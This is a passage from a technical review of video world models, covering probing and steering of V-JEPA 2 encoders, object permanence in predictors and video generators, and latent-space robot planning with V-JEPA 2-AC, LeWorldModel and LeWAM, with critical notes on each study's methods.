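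Joseph and colleagues see this as evidence that direction and plausibility rely on a shared mechanism. But blocking three time steps reduces plausibility accuracy to about chance while leaving most of the direction information readable. The combined block nearly eliminates direction information, yet plausibility accuracy stays about ten points above chance. The encoder can therefore retain some information about plausibility when direction is almost unreadable, which is better evidence than the angles that the two are separate.

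The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether nearby attention is especially important. Blocking everything within three time steps removes 44 of the 64 possible pairs of time steps, including many that are hardly local. The study does not report the effect of blocking distant tokens instead, or of blocking nearby tokens in other layers. Either comparison would show whether the local heads at the jump matter more than other attention.

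### Steering the decoded direction

At the end of the jump, many units in the network each respond most strongly to one direction of motion and less as the motion turns away from it. Their preferred directions cover the full circle. Neuroscientists call this a population code because the direction can be worked out from the combined activity of many units.

Joseph and colleagues then tried to change the direction of motion that a probe reads from layer 8. They took videos of balls rolling in eight directions and edited the features to make all of them read as the same target direction. Editing the features along one probe's direction had almost no effect, leaving an average error of more than 80 degrees, compared with the roughly 90 degrees expected without editing. Editing them along all the probe directions together reduced the error to less than half a degree.

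The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edit was calculated to make those same probes give the target answer. An appendix reports a fairer test, which applied a new probe, trained on other videos, to the edited features. The new probe's error fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees when the edit used 20 steering probes, but stayed above 50 degrees with one to five. The edit therefore also affects the output of a probe that wasn't used to design it, but less precisely than the second result suggests.

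In both tests, the researchers steered only the decoded direction. They did not run the edited features through V-JEPA 2's predictor to see whether it would predict a ball rolling the other way. The February version of the study introduces steering as a way to change a model's prediction, while the abstract of the July conference version more accurately describes it as changing "the decoded direction".

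A model that answers questions about video can fail to use information that a probe can read from its encoder. In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a linear probe recovered the direction of motion with 99.8% accuracy from the vision encoder and 96.5% from the features passed to the language model, but the full model still failed to report the direction correctly.

Alam reports that plausibility is much easier to steer. Adding a single vector to the features of the small VideoMAE raised the probe's estimated probability that a video was impossible to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the estimate to zero. But the vector consists of the probe's weights, so adding enough of it has to raise the probe's score. Alam also found that adding the vector after layer 5 had no effect, and concluded that the physical information is in the earlier layers. However, the probe reads layer 5, so changes to later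 layers cannot affect its score.

### Whether the encoder contains a physics engine

Cognitive scientists disagree about how people judge physical events. Some propose that the mind runs a rough simulation, like the physics engine of a video game, and updates a few variables such as position and velocity. Others propose that people use separate rules and shortcuts for different situations. Joseph and colleagues derive five predictions from the simulation theory and argue that V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 violate all of them, though each finding has another possible explanation.

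| Prediction for a physics engine | Finding | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It derives acceleration from velocity | Acceleration is readable as early as velocity | In these videos, average speed gives away the acceleration |
| It stores velocity as horizontal and vertical components | Speed is readable before direction | Early layers may register only the amount of change |
| It uses the same motion variables for different tasks | Direction and plausibility occupy unrelated subspaces | The encoder may store the result apart from its inputs |
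| It stores each variable in a few dimensions | Direction takes up dozens of dimensions | The encoder may store many copies of one variable |
| It keeps an object's motion in one place | Direction is readable from tokens across the frame | Attention may copy the object's motion to other tokens |

The findings are evidence against the idea that the encoder stores the ball's velocity as a single number that a researcher could find and change. They do not rule out a general-purpose variable for direction. After the jump, a probe trained on one part of the frame works on another, as one would expect if the encoder represented direction the same way in both places.

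The February paper concludes in favour of heuristic accounts, but the comparison with the brain makes that conclusion harder to defend. If the visual cortex also represents direction through a population code, then finding such a code can't show whether a system uses a physics engine or a set of shortcuts, because the theory of a mental physics engine is also about brains. The July abstract still argues against compact variables, but describes the alternative as distributed, "brain-like" representations, which is closer to what the experiments measured.

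A physics engine must also update the state of a scene from one moment to the next. In these experiments, V-JEPA 2's encoder receives the whole clip and does not have to continue it, so the study does not test whether the model simulates anything. Even if the encoder contains no physics engine, the predictor might, and Joseph and colleagues did not examine the predictor in this way.

They also acknowledge that they studied only two model families, both trained with masks, and that most of their precise measurements come from one ball moving in a straight line. They add that their tests do not isolate contact or force, and so provide little evidence about how the encoder represents solidity or collisions.

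The subspaces also depend on the method used to find them. A linear probe on 1,024 dimensions has more weights than there are ball videos, so many different probes can fit the training data equally well. The number of dimensions found depends on when the researchers stop looking for more. Alam used a similar procedure and found only two or three dimensions for plausibility, while Joseph and colleagues found up to about 20. The models differ, but Alam's probes also started at 70% accuracy, so they had less accuracy to lose before reaching chance.

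## What the predictor keeps of a hidden object

Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2's encoder, but the predictor has to fill in whatever the encoder isn't given. In October 2026, Xie and Alanwar tested whether a hidden object stays in the predictor's output. Surprise scores can't show this directly, because the possible and impossible videos look the same while a screen hides the ball. Their scores diverge only once the ball reappears or fails to. The magic-trick test had left a similar doubt, because prediction error might miss an expectation that the model has. Xie and Alanwar therefore looked at the predictor's output for the hidden region.

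### Two worlds that differ in one strip

They rendered simple scenes in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed, with up to four rectangles moving above it. Halfway through, each scene splits into two versions. The ball carries on in the "present" world and vanishes in the "absent" world. The two worlds are identical except in the strip along the ball's path. The test then has five steps:

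1. Take a window of 32 frames (4.3 seconds) that starts about half a second before the split, while the ball is in view.
2. Remove the strip's tokens from the split onward and run the frozen encoder on the rest, which is the same in both worlds.
3. Let the frozen predictor fill in the missing tokens.
4. Run the encoder on each complete world, to get the strip's features with and without the ball.
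5. At the ball's expected position, check which of the two sets of features the prediction is nearer to.

The last step gives one answer per tubelet (every 0.27 seconds) for about 3.5 seconds. Xie and Alanwar used 60 scenes, with four ball sizes, three numbers of rectangles and five random versions of each combination. The result at each moment is the share of scenes in which the prediction is nearer to the present world. The scenes contain no screen, so the ball is hidden only because its tokens are missing, as in V-JEPA's training.

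A yes-or-no answer does not show how close the call was, so they also computed a signed distance. Let $d_A$ be the L1 distance from the prediction to the encoder's features for the absent world, $d_P$ the distance to its features for the present world, and $D$ the distance between the two worlds' features. The signed distance is then

$$
e=\frac{d_A-d_P}{D}
$$

The value of $e$ is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the present world and $-1$ if it exactly matches the absent world. Suppose the two worlds are 100 units apart, and the prediction is 117 units from the absent world and 120 from the present one. Then $e=(117-120)/100=-0.03$, which means the prediction is slightly closer to the world where the ball is absent. This value of $e$ is the average for ViT-H a quarter of a second after the ball is hidden.

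Three controls show what a "present" reading means:

- **Object never shown.** The researchers remove the same strip, but no ball was ever in the scene. Any "present" readings come from a bias in the test.
- **Box never filled.** Some scenes have a visible box that closes over the ball and later opens. In the control, the box never held a ball.
- **Ball that leaves the frame.** A ball exits the picture just as the box closes. If the prediction still puts a ball in the box, it reflects only that a ball was around.

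### Moving, stationary and boxed objects

The table shows the percentage of each released V-JEPA 2 model's predictions that are closer to the present world, grouped by time since the ball was last visible.

| Object | Model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 0.80 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | ViT-L | 58 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Moving | ViT-H | 92 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 3 |
| Moving | ViT-g | 98 | 17 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
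| Never shown (moving test) | ViT-H | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary | ViT-L | 95 | 25 | 23 | 8 | 12 |
| Stationary | ViT-H | 100 | 83 | 63 | 42 | 52 |
| Stationary | ViT-g | 100 | 12 | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| Never shown (stationary test) | ViT-H | 67 | 23 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

All three models lose a hidden moving ball within 0.3 seconds. A hidden stationary ball reads as present in 41% of scenes for ViT-H, 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g, averaged from half a second to the end of the window. Copying the last visible features forward would give 97% to 98%. The size of the ball makes little difference.

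When a ball is hidden in a closed box, ViT-H's prediction rarely contains the ball when the box opens. If the box moves, the ball appears in 5% of predictions after half a second and in none after two seconds. If the box stays still, the ball appears in 3% to 17% of predictions.

An "absent" result for the moving ball could mean that the predictor has lost the ball's position, rather than that it lacks object permanence. The L1 loss favours the median outcome, so if the ball has less than a 50% chance of being at a particular spot, the best prediction for that spot looks like background, even if the ball is certain to be somewhere in the strip. The stationary box is better evidence, because the position of its contents is nearly certain.

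The predictor also seems to fill gaps from whatever is right next to them. In one test, Xie and Alanwar left the strip visible for the last four frames, which showed the ball. The reveal affected only the last hidden tubelet, where the share rose from 0% to 15%. A model that used both ends of the gap should have placed the ball between them.

### When most of the frame is hidden

The main test removes only one strip of the frame, whereas V-JEPA's training masks hide about 90% of the clip. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the test with masks closer to those used in training. They masked a block ahead of the ball in every frame and let the ball approach it for 2.1 seconds. A quarter of a second after entering the block, the ball read as present in 8% of scenes for ViT-L, 52% for ViT-H and 33% for ViT-g. After that, no model exceeded 30%.

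They then also hid a random 90% of the remaining context, but left the ball's approach visible. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds, but ViT-H kept it for 1.1 seconds, with shares between 87% and 100%. The control fell from 70% in the first tubelet to 2%. This suggests that ViT-H can carry a moving object forward with few visible patches nearby to fill in from.

This exception may help explain why ViT-H also scores much higher than the other two sizes on IntPhys. The IntPhys surprise test hides every later frame completely, so the predictor has nothing from the same moment to copy. Running the hidden-object test with all later frames masked would show whether the two results are related.

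### The trace in the prediction

The prediction keeps some trace of the ball. ViT-H's average signed distance for a moving ball drops from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first quarter of a second, and this small change is enough to lower the share from 92% to zero. If no ball was ever shown, the distance at that point is −0.094, and the gap between the two distances persists for the whole window.

Errors unrelated to the ball shrink the signed distance, so Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the prediction lies along the line between the two worlds. With $p$ for the prediction, $a$ for the features of the absent world and $b$ for those of the present world, this position is

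$$
\alpha=\frac{(p-a)\cdot(b-a)}{(b-a)\cdot(b-a)}
$$

The absent world is at 0 and the present world at 1. Half a second after a moving ball is hidden, ViT-H's prediction is at 0.43. The never-shown control is at 0.14 and a copy of the last view is at 0.87. The prediction therefore retains about 40% of what the copy does:

$$
\frac{0.43-0.14}{0.87-0.14}\approx 0.40
$$

For a closed box, the figure falls from 41% after half a second to 14% after 2.9 seconds. If the ball leaves the frame, the reading stays close to that of the control in which the ball was never shown, so the trace reflects where the ball should be, not just that the scene contained one. Any later stage that needs a yes-or-no answer on whether the ball is there would still usually get "no".

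### What the encoder has and the predictor leaves out

A linear probe on the encoder's tokens detects a visible ball with 100% accuracy, even when the ball's radius is only four pixels. In the box scenes, a probe on the box's own tokens detects whether the ball is inside after the box closes, with 91% to 100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds that the window allows. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output for the opened box, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

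The predictor can fail to use information that it receives because it has its own learned weights. In a single simplified attention step, the update for a hidden position $m$ is

$$
h_m=\sum_i a_{mi}\,V z_i
$$

where $z_i$ are the encoder's tokens, $a_{mi}$ is the attention that position $m$ pays to token $i$, and $V$ is a learned matrix. Suppose a box's token contains a component $u$ that marks a ball inside. It adds $a_{mi}Vu$ to the prediction. If the attention is close to zero, or if $V$ maps $u$ to almost nothing, the ball drops out. A probe has separate weights, which training can point straight at $u$. Pretraining strengthens the predictor's route only if doing so reduces the loss, and the contents of closed boxes probably account for very little of the loss on ordinary video.

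The encoder's high accuracy is also not evidence of memory. The encoder processes all 32 frames together and attends both forward and backward in time, so a token for the closed box can draw on frames in which the ball was still visible. If the window started after the box closed, the encoder would have no such frames to draw on. Memory would require a state that carries over from one window to the next. Xie and Alanwar also report no exit control for this probe, so the box's tokens may record that a ball was in the scene rather than that it is in the box.

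The distance rule may exaggerate the gap. In *The JEPA Predictor*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) used V-JEPA 2's predictor to fill in masked parts of photographs. A probe trained on the completed features classified the photographs well, even though the predicted features looked uninformative when judged by their distance from the encoder's. In pilot tests, a probe trained on full encoder features fell to near chance on the completed features. Applying the encoder's probe to the predictor's output could therefore also exaggerate the gap.

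Xie and Alanwar also trained a probe on the predictor's output. For ViT-H, it distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from either control with at least 99% accuracy, so the output reflects what happened earlier. But the controls show different events before the box opens, and the probe may detect any of those differences. The safest interpretation is that the predictor receives and passes on some information about the ball, but does not use it to produce a prediction that resembles the encoder's representation of a ball.

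If the predictor's main problem is access to earlier tokens, an easier route to them should help. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding 3 million trainable parameters to a frozen V-JEPA 2 ViT-g. The new parts select and compress tokens from early, middle and recent context frames, and extra tokens carry the result into the predictor. Accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, or from 266 to 275 of the 506 pairs. This gain is too small to support much of a conclusion about access. On fixed-camera immutability scenes, accuracy rose from 46% to 63%, but there are only about 50 such pairs and each model used its own best context length.

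### Training the predictor on boxes

Xie and Alanwar also tested how easily training could close the gap. They froze the encoder and trained ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes in which a ball may enter a box that later opens. In most batches, the predictor had to fill in the inside of the opened box. After this training, its prediction contained the ball in 100% of test scenes at every delay up to 2.9 seconds, for both moving and stationary boxes. The controls stayed between 0% and 2%.

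The training and test scenes came from the same renderer, so a high score is unsurprising. With backgrounds from natural video, the share was still 85% to 97%. But the predictor seems to have learned a fixed response. In the plain strip test, it continued to predict a ball for over a second and a half even when the final frames showed an empty strip.

The same training raised the IntPhys score of ViT-H from 84.2% to 93.3%, ViT-L from 61.4% to 64.4%, and ViT-g from 54.2% to 75.0%. To test whether object permanence explained these gains, Xie and Alanwar trained three more versions of the ViT-H predictor without the special box masks. One version trained on the same moving scenes, and another on scenes where nothing moved. The third trained on scenes where the ball, box and rectangles jumped to random positions in every frame, so the predictor couldn't follow any object from one frame to the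 next. The table gives the results in percent.

| ViT-H predictor | IntPhys | Moving ball present after 1.07 s | Ball present in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 84.2 | 3 | at most 17 |
| Trained with box masks | 93.3 | not reported | 100 |
| Moving scenes, no box masks | 94.3 | 88 | at most 30 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8 | 18 | at most 30 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7 | 58 | at most 30 |

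The predictors trained on moving or motionless scenes match the box-trained one on IntPhys, although neither reliably keeps a ball in a box. The motionless version also loses a moving ball quickly. Even training on random jumps raises the score by 4.5 points, nearly half of the largest gain, so much of the improvement may come from getting used to simple rendered scenes. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule, since the motionless and random versions score about the same with the minimum over context lengths. The gains do not carry over to IntPhys 2, where the box-trained predictor scores 51% to 54%, about the same as the released one.

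The random version is a problem for the hidden-object test too. It keeps a stationary ball in 88% to 100% of scenes, although the objects in its training scenes never stayed in place. Evidently, a model can do well after training on this renderer without learning that objects persist, perhaps because the predictor learns to copy what it last received. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that they need other renderers and real video to separate the effect of training on this renderer from learning that objects persist.

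### Training on natural video

After further training on natural video, what the predictor kept of a hidden object depended on the masks used. In one experiment, Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-H's predictor for 20,000 steps on video of hands and robots handling objects. Half of the batches used masks that hid a region from some moment until the end of the clip. After this training, the predictor kept a hidden ball for 1.1 seconds if it was moving and for the whole window if it was stationary.

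The researchers added a third world, in which the ball stops where it was last seen, to find out where the predictor placed the moving ball. After 0.8 seconds, the prediction was nearest the stopped ball in 77% of scenes and nearest the moving ball in 18%. The predictor had learned to leave a hidden object in place, so it showed object permanence but not continuity of motion.

Masks that hide a region in every frame, as in V-JEPA's original training, had a different effect. Xie and Alanwar trained both networks of ViT-L with these masks for 16,000 steps, twice on the manipulation video and once on internet-style clips. All three resulting predictors kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, and for two of them the prediction was more often nearest the moving ball than the stopped one. But they kept a stationary ball in only 15% to 37% of scenes after a second.

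A model trained to predict features with V-JEPA's usual masks can therefore retain information about hidden objects. It is unclear why the released models do not. The new runs also differed from the original training in clip length, masking ratio and choice of video, and Xie and Alanwar did not test these changes separately. They also did not check whether retraining made the models worse at other tasks, such as recognising actions.

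### VideoMAE and COSMOS

VideoMAE predicts pixels, so the researchers compared its reconstruction of the strip with the pixels of the two worlds. The large version kept the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions did not keep any ball. The researchers had to give the ball a checkered texture because VideoMAE's normalised pixel targets made a plain ball register as present even when it was never visible.

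For COSMOS, Xie and Alanwar used the probabilities that it assigns to upcoming tokens. They gave it a scene in which a ball enters a box, then compared how probable it found the two possible endings. For each scene they computed

$$
\ell=\log p(\text{ball in the opened box})-\log p(\text{empty box})
$$

and subtracted the same quantity for a scene in which the ball leaves the frame. A positive difference means that COSMOS favours the ball more when it actually went into the box. The table gives the average difference in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

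| Box | Hidden for | Difference from exit control | Scenes with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +20.7 | 97% |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +18.7 | 87% |
| Moving | 1.07 s | −2.7 | 53% |
| Moving | 2.13 s | −10.3 | 23% |

COSMOS keeps track of a ball hidden in a stationary box for at least two seconds, longer than the released V-JEPA 2, but it does not keep track of one in a moving box. In the exit control, where the ball has left the frame, COSMOS favours a ball in the box at least as much as when the ball is inside. The moving box's score of about +20, relative to a box that never held a ball, therefore reflects the earlier presence of a ball rather than memory that it is in the box.

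These comparisons cover only one pixel model and one token model. COSMOS was tested on 30 scenes per condition and below its training resolution. Xie and Alanwar can't explain why its differences for the moving box are negative.

### A coin in a closing hand

In videos of real hands, the encoder itself loses information about an object once it is hidden. Xie and Alanwar took first-person videos of hands that close and reopen, and added an image of a coin to the open palm. A linear probe on the hand's tokens detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56% to 59% once it had closed. Training the predictor alone can't fully fix this, because the encoder's output no longer contains enough information about the coin.

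The researchers first trained the predictor on clips in which the coin was in the hand when the hand closed, and clips in which the coin was never there. The predictor learned a shortcut and still predicted a coin in every test clip where the coin had been removed before the hand closed. The researchers then added synthetic box scenes and clips in which the coin was removed, and trained the encoder as well.

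On eight held-out events, the new model always predicted a coin when one was in the hand, and never did when the coin had been removed or never shown. It did nearly as well on two people it had not trained on. In two training runs, it predicted a coin 75% and 100% of the time when one was in the hand, and 0% of the time in the other two cases. That test had only four events, and only two of them included a removed coin. On hands from the magic videos, the model distinguished the cases much less well, predicting a coin 56% of the time when it was in the hand and about 40% of the time when it had been removed.

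This training lowered the IntPhys score to between 27% and 31%, well below chance. A model can therefore get better at keeping a particular hidden object while its benchmark score falls sharply.

Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2.1 or the action-conditioned robot model. All their ball-and-box results for the released V-JEPA 2 come from one renderer, with one speed and 60 scenes per time point, so percentages near 50% have a margin of error of about 13 points. They also did not run the two-world test on real video of objects going behind or into other things, though suitable footage exists. Van Hoorick and colleagues (2023) combined synthetic and annotated real videos of this kind in *Tracking Through Containers and Occluders in the Wild*, and found that two video transformers trained to track objects still fell well short of object permanence.

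### Video generators that look away

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence in 23 video generators, using 9,600 videos in which the camera turns away from an event and back again. In one scene, a cat on the floor is about to jump onto a bed as the camera turns away. When the camera returns, the cat should be on the bed, but generators often show it on the floor or leave it out. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models tend to resume an object in the state it was in when it left view.

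Their scores support this less clearly than their examples do. Only 2,073 of the videos hid the object and brought it back clearly enough to judge. A language model estimated whether the object's state in these videos was right, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gen3C, the generator that brought objects back most often, scored 0.64 after the return but only 0.56 for events in plain view, so the 0.64 can't be attributed to the object being hidden. The two figures also come from different sets of videos. Comparing the returned objects with each other is more informative. Gen3C scored 0.71 when the object had moved and 0.56 when it had changed in place, for example by being folded.

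Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) included a better baseline in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*. They asked video generators to show processes such as a match burning or an air mattress deflating, and hid part of each one with an obstacle, darkness or a camera turn. For Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced in about 85% of videos when it stayed in view but only about 17% when it was hidden. Every model produced a correct and consistent result in fewer than 10% of the hidden cases. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the videos, so individual scores may be wrong, but judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

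Generators do much better when a hidden object only has to stay the same. *PAN 2* (2026) reports scores of 65.9% to 96.8% for keeping the identity and state of things that go out of view, such as a jar in a cupboard. A model can score well on the jar and still fail on burning matches, because it can preserve the jar by reproducing its last appearance. After training with masks that ran to the end of the clip, V-JEPA 2's predictor similarly kept the hidden ball but stopped it in place.

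*World Observer* (2026) avoids the problem by generating a second view alongside the main one to cover the area the main camera has left. In its examples, an object that keeps moving while out of the main view returns in the right place. The second view keeps the object visible, so the generator doesn't have to predict something that no camera shows.

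## From recognising impossible events to planning actions

A model that only watches video has to predict one future, whereas a robot has to compare the futures that would follow from each action it might take. Planning with a joint-embedding model therefore requires a predictor that takes actions as input and can run on its own output to predict several steps ahead. It also requires a way to rank the predicted outcomes, which most current planners do by measuring their distance in feature space from an image of the goal. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes learning features by prediction, as V-JEPA does, from learning the effects of actions, which planning requires.

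### How V-JEPA 2-AC chooses an action

V-JEPA 2's original predictor has no input for actions, so Assran and colleagues trained a new one for V-JEPA 2-AC:

1. They froze the largest V-JEPA 2 encoder, ViT-g, and ran it on one frame at a time. It turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of tokens, each with 1,408 numbers.
2. For training data they used just under 62 hours of video from Droid, a collection of recordings in which people operate a Franka robot arm by remote control. The clips last four seconds, at four frames per second. They carry no rewards or task labels, and some show failed attempts.
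3. Seven numbers describe the arm in each frame: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next.
4. The new predictor, a transformer with about 300 million parameters, receives the frames, arm states and actions so far and predicts the features of the next frame. Training minimises the L1 distance to the actual features. A second loss makes the predictor take two steps in a row, using its first prediction as input for the second.

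To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns it into goal features $z_g$. If $z_k$ stands for the features of the current frame and $s_k$ for the current state of the arm, the cost of a sequence of $T$ actions is

$$
\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T})=\big\|P(\hat a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)-z_g\big\|_1
$$

where $P(\hat a_{1:T};\,s_k,z_k)$ is the predicted features after the last action. The planner looks for a cheap sequence with the cross-entropy method. It draws candidates at random from a bell curve, keeps the ones with the lowest cost, fits a new bell curve to those, and repeats. The robot then carries out only the first action, takes a new picture and plans again.

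Suppose the features were just two numbers, the gripper's position along the table and its height. The gripper is at (1, 1) and the goal is (4, 1).

| Candidate action | Predicted features | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | (3, 1) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Stay | (1, 1) | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Move up | (1, 3) | 3 + 2 = 5 |

The robot moves right. If the arm falls short and the next picture shows it at (2.5, 1), the planner works out the next move from there, so the error in the first prediction does not carry over. V-JEPA 2-AC plans the same way, but it represents each frame with about 360,000 numbers instead of two.

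Replanning can make up for rough predictions, because a robot that keeps moving in the right direction will still reach its target. In one reaching task, Assran and colleagues plotted how the planner scored many possible moves. The correct move was 10 cm along one axis, and the best-scoring move was about 5 cm in the same direction.

### Robot results

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that outputs actions directly from images. Octo had already been trained on over a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues fine-tuned it on Droid. The table shows the number of successes for each task out of 20 trials across both laboratories.

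| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 20 | 20 |
| Grasp a cup | 13 | 3 |
| Grasp a box | 5 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 3 |
| Move while holding a box | 15 | 14 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 16 | 3 |
| Pick up and place a box | 13 | 2 |

With 20 trials, a success rate near 65% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials when the task was to pick up and place the box, but in only 5 of 20 when the task was just to grasp it, even though placing the box requires grasping it. The two tasks used different goal images, so their success rates don't depend only on the skill each task is named after.

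In one of the laboratories, Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, which they fine-tuned on the same robot data. Cosmos reached the target position in eight of ten trials, but never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. It took four minutes to choose each action with 80 candidates per round, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800. V-JEPA 2-AC may therefore have done better partly because it considered more candidates.

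"V-JEPA 2: Self-Supervised Video Models Enable Understanding, Prediction and Planning" lists three main limitations of V-JEPA 2-AC. The model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move, and the robot's base is often out of view, so the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Longer plans also accumulate more prediction errors, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the plan's length. Finally, the user has to supply a goal image, which would often be less convenient than an instruction in words.

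For pick-and-place, the robot received three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. It worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. By choosing these images, people did most of the long-range planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, the robot planned only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues say that carrying an object without dropping it takes a basic understanding of intuitive physics, but a planner could also do this by keeping the gripper closed, as it is in the goal image.

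### Latent planning in 2026

Much of the research since then uses smaller models and simulated tasks. DINO-WM, a separate model from DINO-world that Zhou and colleagues released in 2024, combines a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, with a learned action-conditioned predictor. JEPA-WM, by Terver and colleagues, keeps the encoder and changes the predictor. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), Terver and colleagues found that the combination of action conditioning and prediction in feature space makes such models useful for planning.

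*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trained the encoder and the predictor together from pixels, with no frozen target or moving average. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. To prevent collapse, a penalty called SIGReg pushes the features toward a bell-curve distribution in every direction, which a constant output cannot satisfy. The planner minimises the squared distance between the predicted features and the goal features.

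LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It beat DINO-WM and PLDM, another model trained from pixels, on Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block into position) and on Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm). DINO-WM did slightly better than LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated arm. Both other models did better than LeWorldModel on Two-Room, the easiest task, in which a dot has to pass through a door.

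Its plans cover only 25 simulation steps. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) predicts each future state directly from the current state and the actions leading up to it, instead of one step at a time, so errors build up less. Searching through action sequences still gets harder as plans get longer.

In *LeWAM* (October 2026), Fu, Siebert and colleagues added a policy, a part of the network that proposes actions, and trained it together with the encoder and predictor. The planner adjusts the proposed action sequences by gradient descent to bring the predicted features closer to the goal. Compared with LeWorldModel, average success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with a goal 100 steps away. Planning was 32 times faster. Another model from the same month, described in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026),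 is also called LeWAM.

The second average covers four tasks with very different results. In Scene, a robot arm manipulates a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons, and in Puzzle it presses buttons in a grid. The table shows success rates in percent for goals 25 and 100 steps away.

| Task | Length of 100 steps | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps |
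|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 10 s | 94.7 | 43.3 | 68.7 | 2.7 |
| Cube | 5 s | 100 | 82.0 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Scene | 5 s | 82.7 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| Puzzle | 5 s | 74.0 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

"Long-horizon" here means five to ten seconds, and LeWAM almost always fails on Puzzle at that distance.

Most of LeWAM's success also comes from the policy. On the same four tasks with nearby goals, the policy alone succeeds 86.7% of the time, and planning raises this to 91.5%. The policy learned by imitating recorded actions, so it can propose a good push without a prediction of its effect. When Fu and colleagues removed the policy and planned with the cross-entropy method, LeWAM did better than LeWorldModel on Cube (86.0% vs. 63.8%) but worse on Push-T (84.0% vs. 92.4%).

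Success rates also need a baseline. Under Cube's original scoring rule, a robot that did nothing succeeded in 42.7% of episodes, because the cube often barely moved between the start and the goal. Fu and colleagues now require the gripper to be in the right place too, which lowers that figure to 2.7%. They tested the policy on a physical robot without planning, and it succeeded in 30 of 90 trials, compared with 35 for Diffusion Policy, a standard imitation method.

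### Whether the predictor uses the action

A predictor could receive an action and ignore it, for instance by predicting that whatever is moving will keep moving. Hristov and colleagues checked this in LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. They took recorded episodes, kept the outcome the same, and gave the predictor the opposite of the agent's actual actions. Average prediction error over 256 episodes per task rose in all three models, so the models do use the action.

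Colour changes also raised the error, although nothing had moved differently. Hristov and colleagues compared a 60-degree hue shift on Push-T with a wrong action that changed the pixels by a similar amount. The hue shift raised DINO-WM's error by 0.050, and the wrong action raised it by 0.003. For JEPA-WM, the increases were 0.017 and 0.003. The baselines differed because the hue test used a motionless scene and the action test used a moving one. The total error was higher for the wrong action.

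Maes and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for LeWorldModel. Its error rose significantly when objects jumped to a random place, but not when they suddenly changed colour. The colour changes may still have had an effect that was too small to detect in their test.

A model that responds strongly to colour can still be useful for planning. Every candidate action starts from the same picture and aims for the same goal image, so a difference in lighting between the two can add the same amount to every cost without changing which action is best. The difference becomes a problem when colour and position affect the same features. In the earlier example, if different lighting changed the first number of the goal from 4 to 2, moving right and staying put would both have a cost of 1, and the planner could not use cost to choose between them.

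The wrong-action test leaves out much of what a planner has to do. Telling an action from its opposite is easier than ranking hundreds of similar candidates, which the cross-entropy method requires in its last rounds. The test also didn't measure planning success or include V-JEPA 2-AC.

### From a physics test to a plan

It is tempting to infer from a good physics score that a model will plan well, or from a bad one that it can't. There is an argument against both inferences:

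1. Physics tests mostly examine an encoder or a predictor that only watches.
2. A planner uses a different predictor, together with a distance to a goal.
3. A physical fact can therefore be decodable from the features without affecting any choice.
4. A planner can also succeed at short tasks in plain view without object permanence.

The first two steps hold for V-JEPA 2. Its robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, has a new predictor, so Xie and Alanwar's finding that the original predictor soon loses a hidden ball does not directly apply. The encoder is shared, but in most physics tests it processes a clip, so its features can record that a ball went behind a screen. In V-JEPA 2-AC it processes single frames, so a frame's features cannot contain anything shown only in earlier frames. LeWorldModel is an exception to the first step, because Maes and colleagues measured surprise in the same predictor that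 is used for planning.

The third step follows from the cost. Add a third number to the example, equal to 1 if there is a coin in a closed box, and suppose the goal image gives it the value 0. If none of the three actions changes the number, each cost rises by 1:

$$
1,\;3,\;5\;\longrightarrow\;2,\;4,\;6
$$

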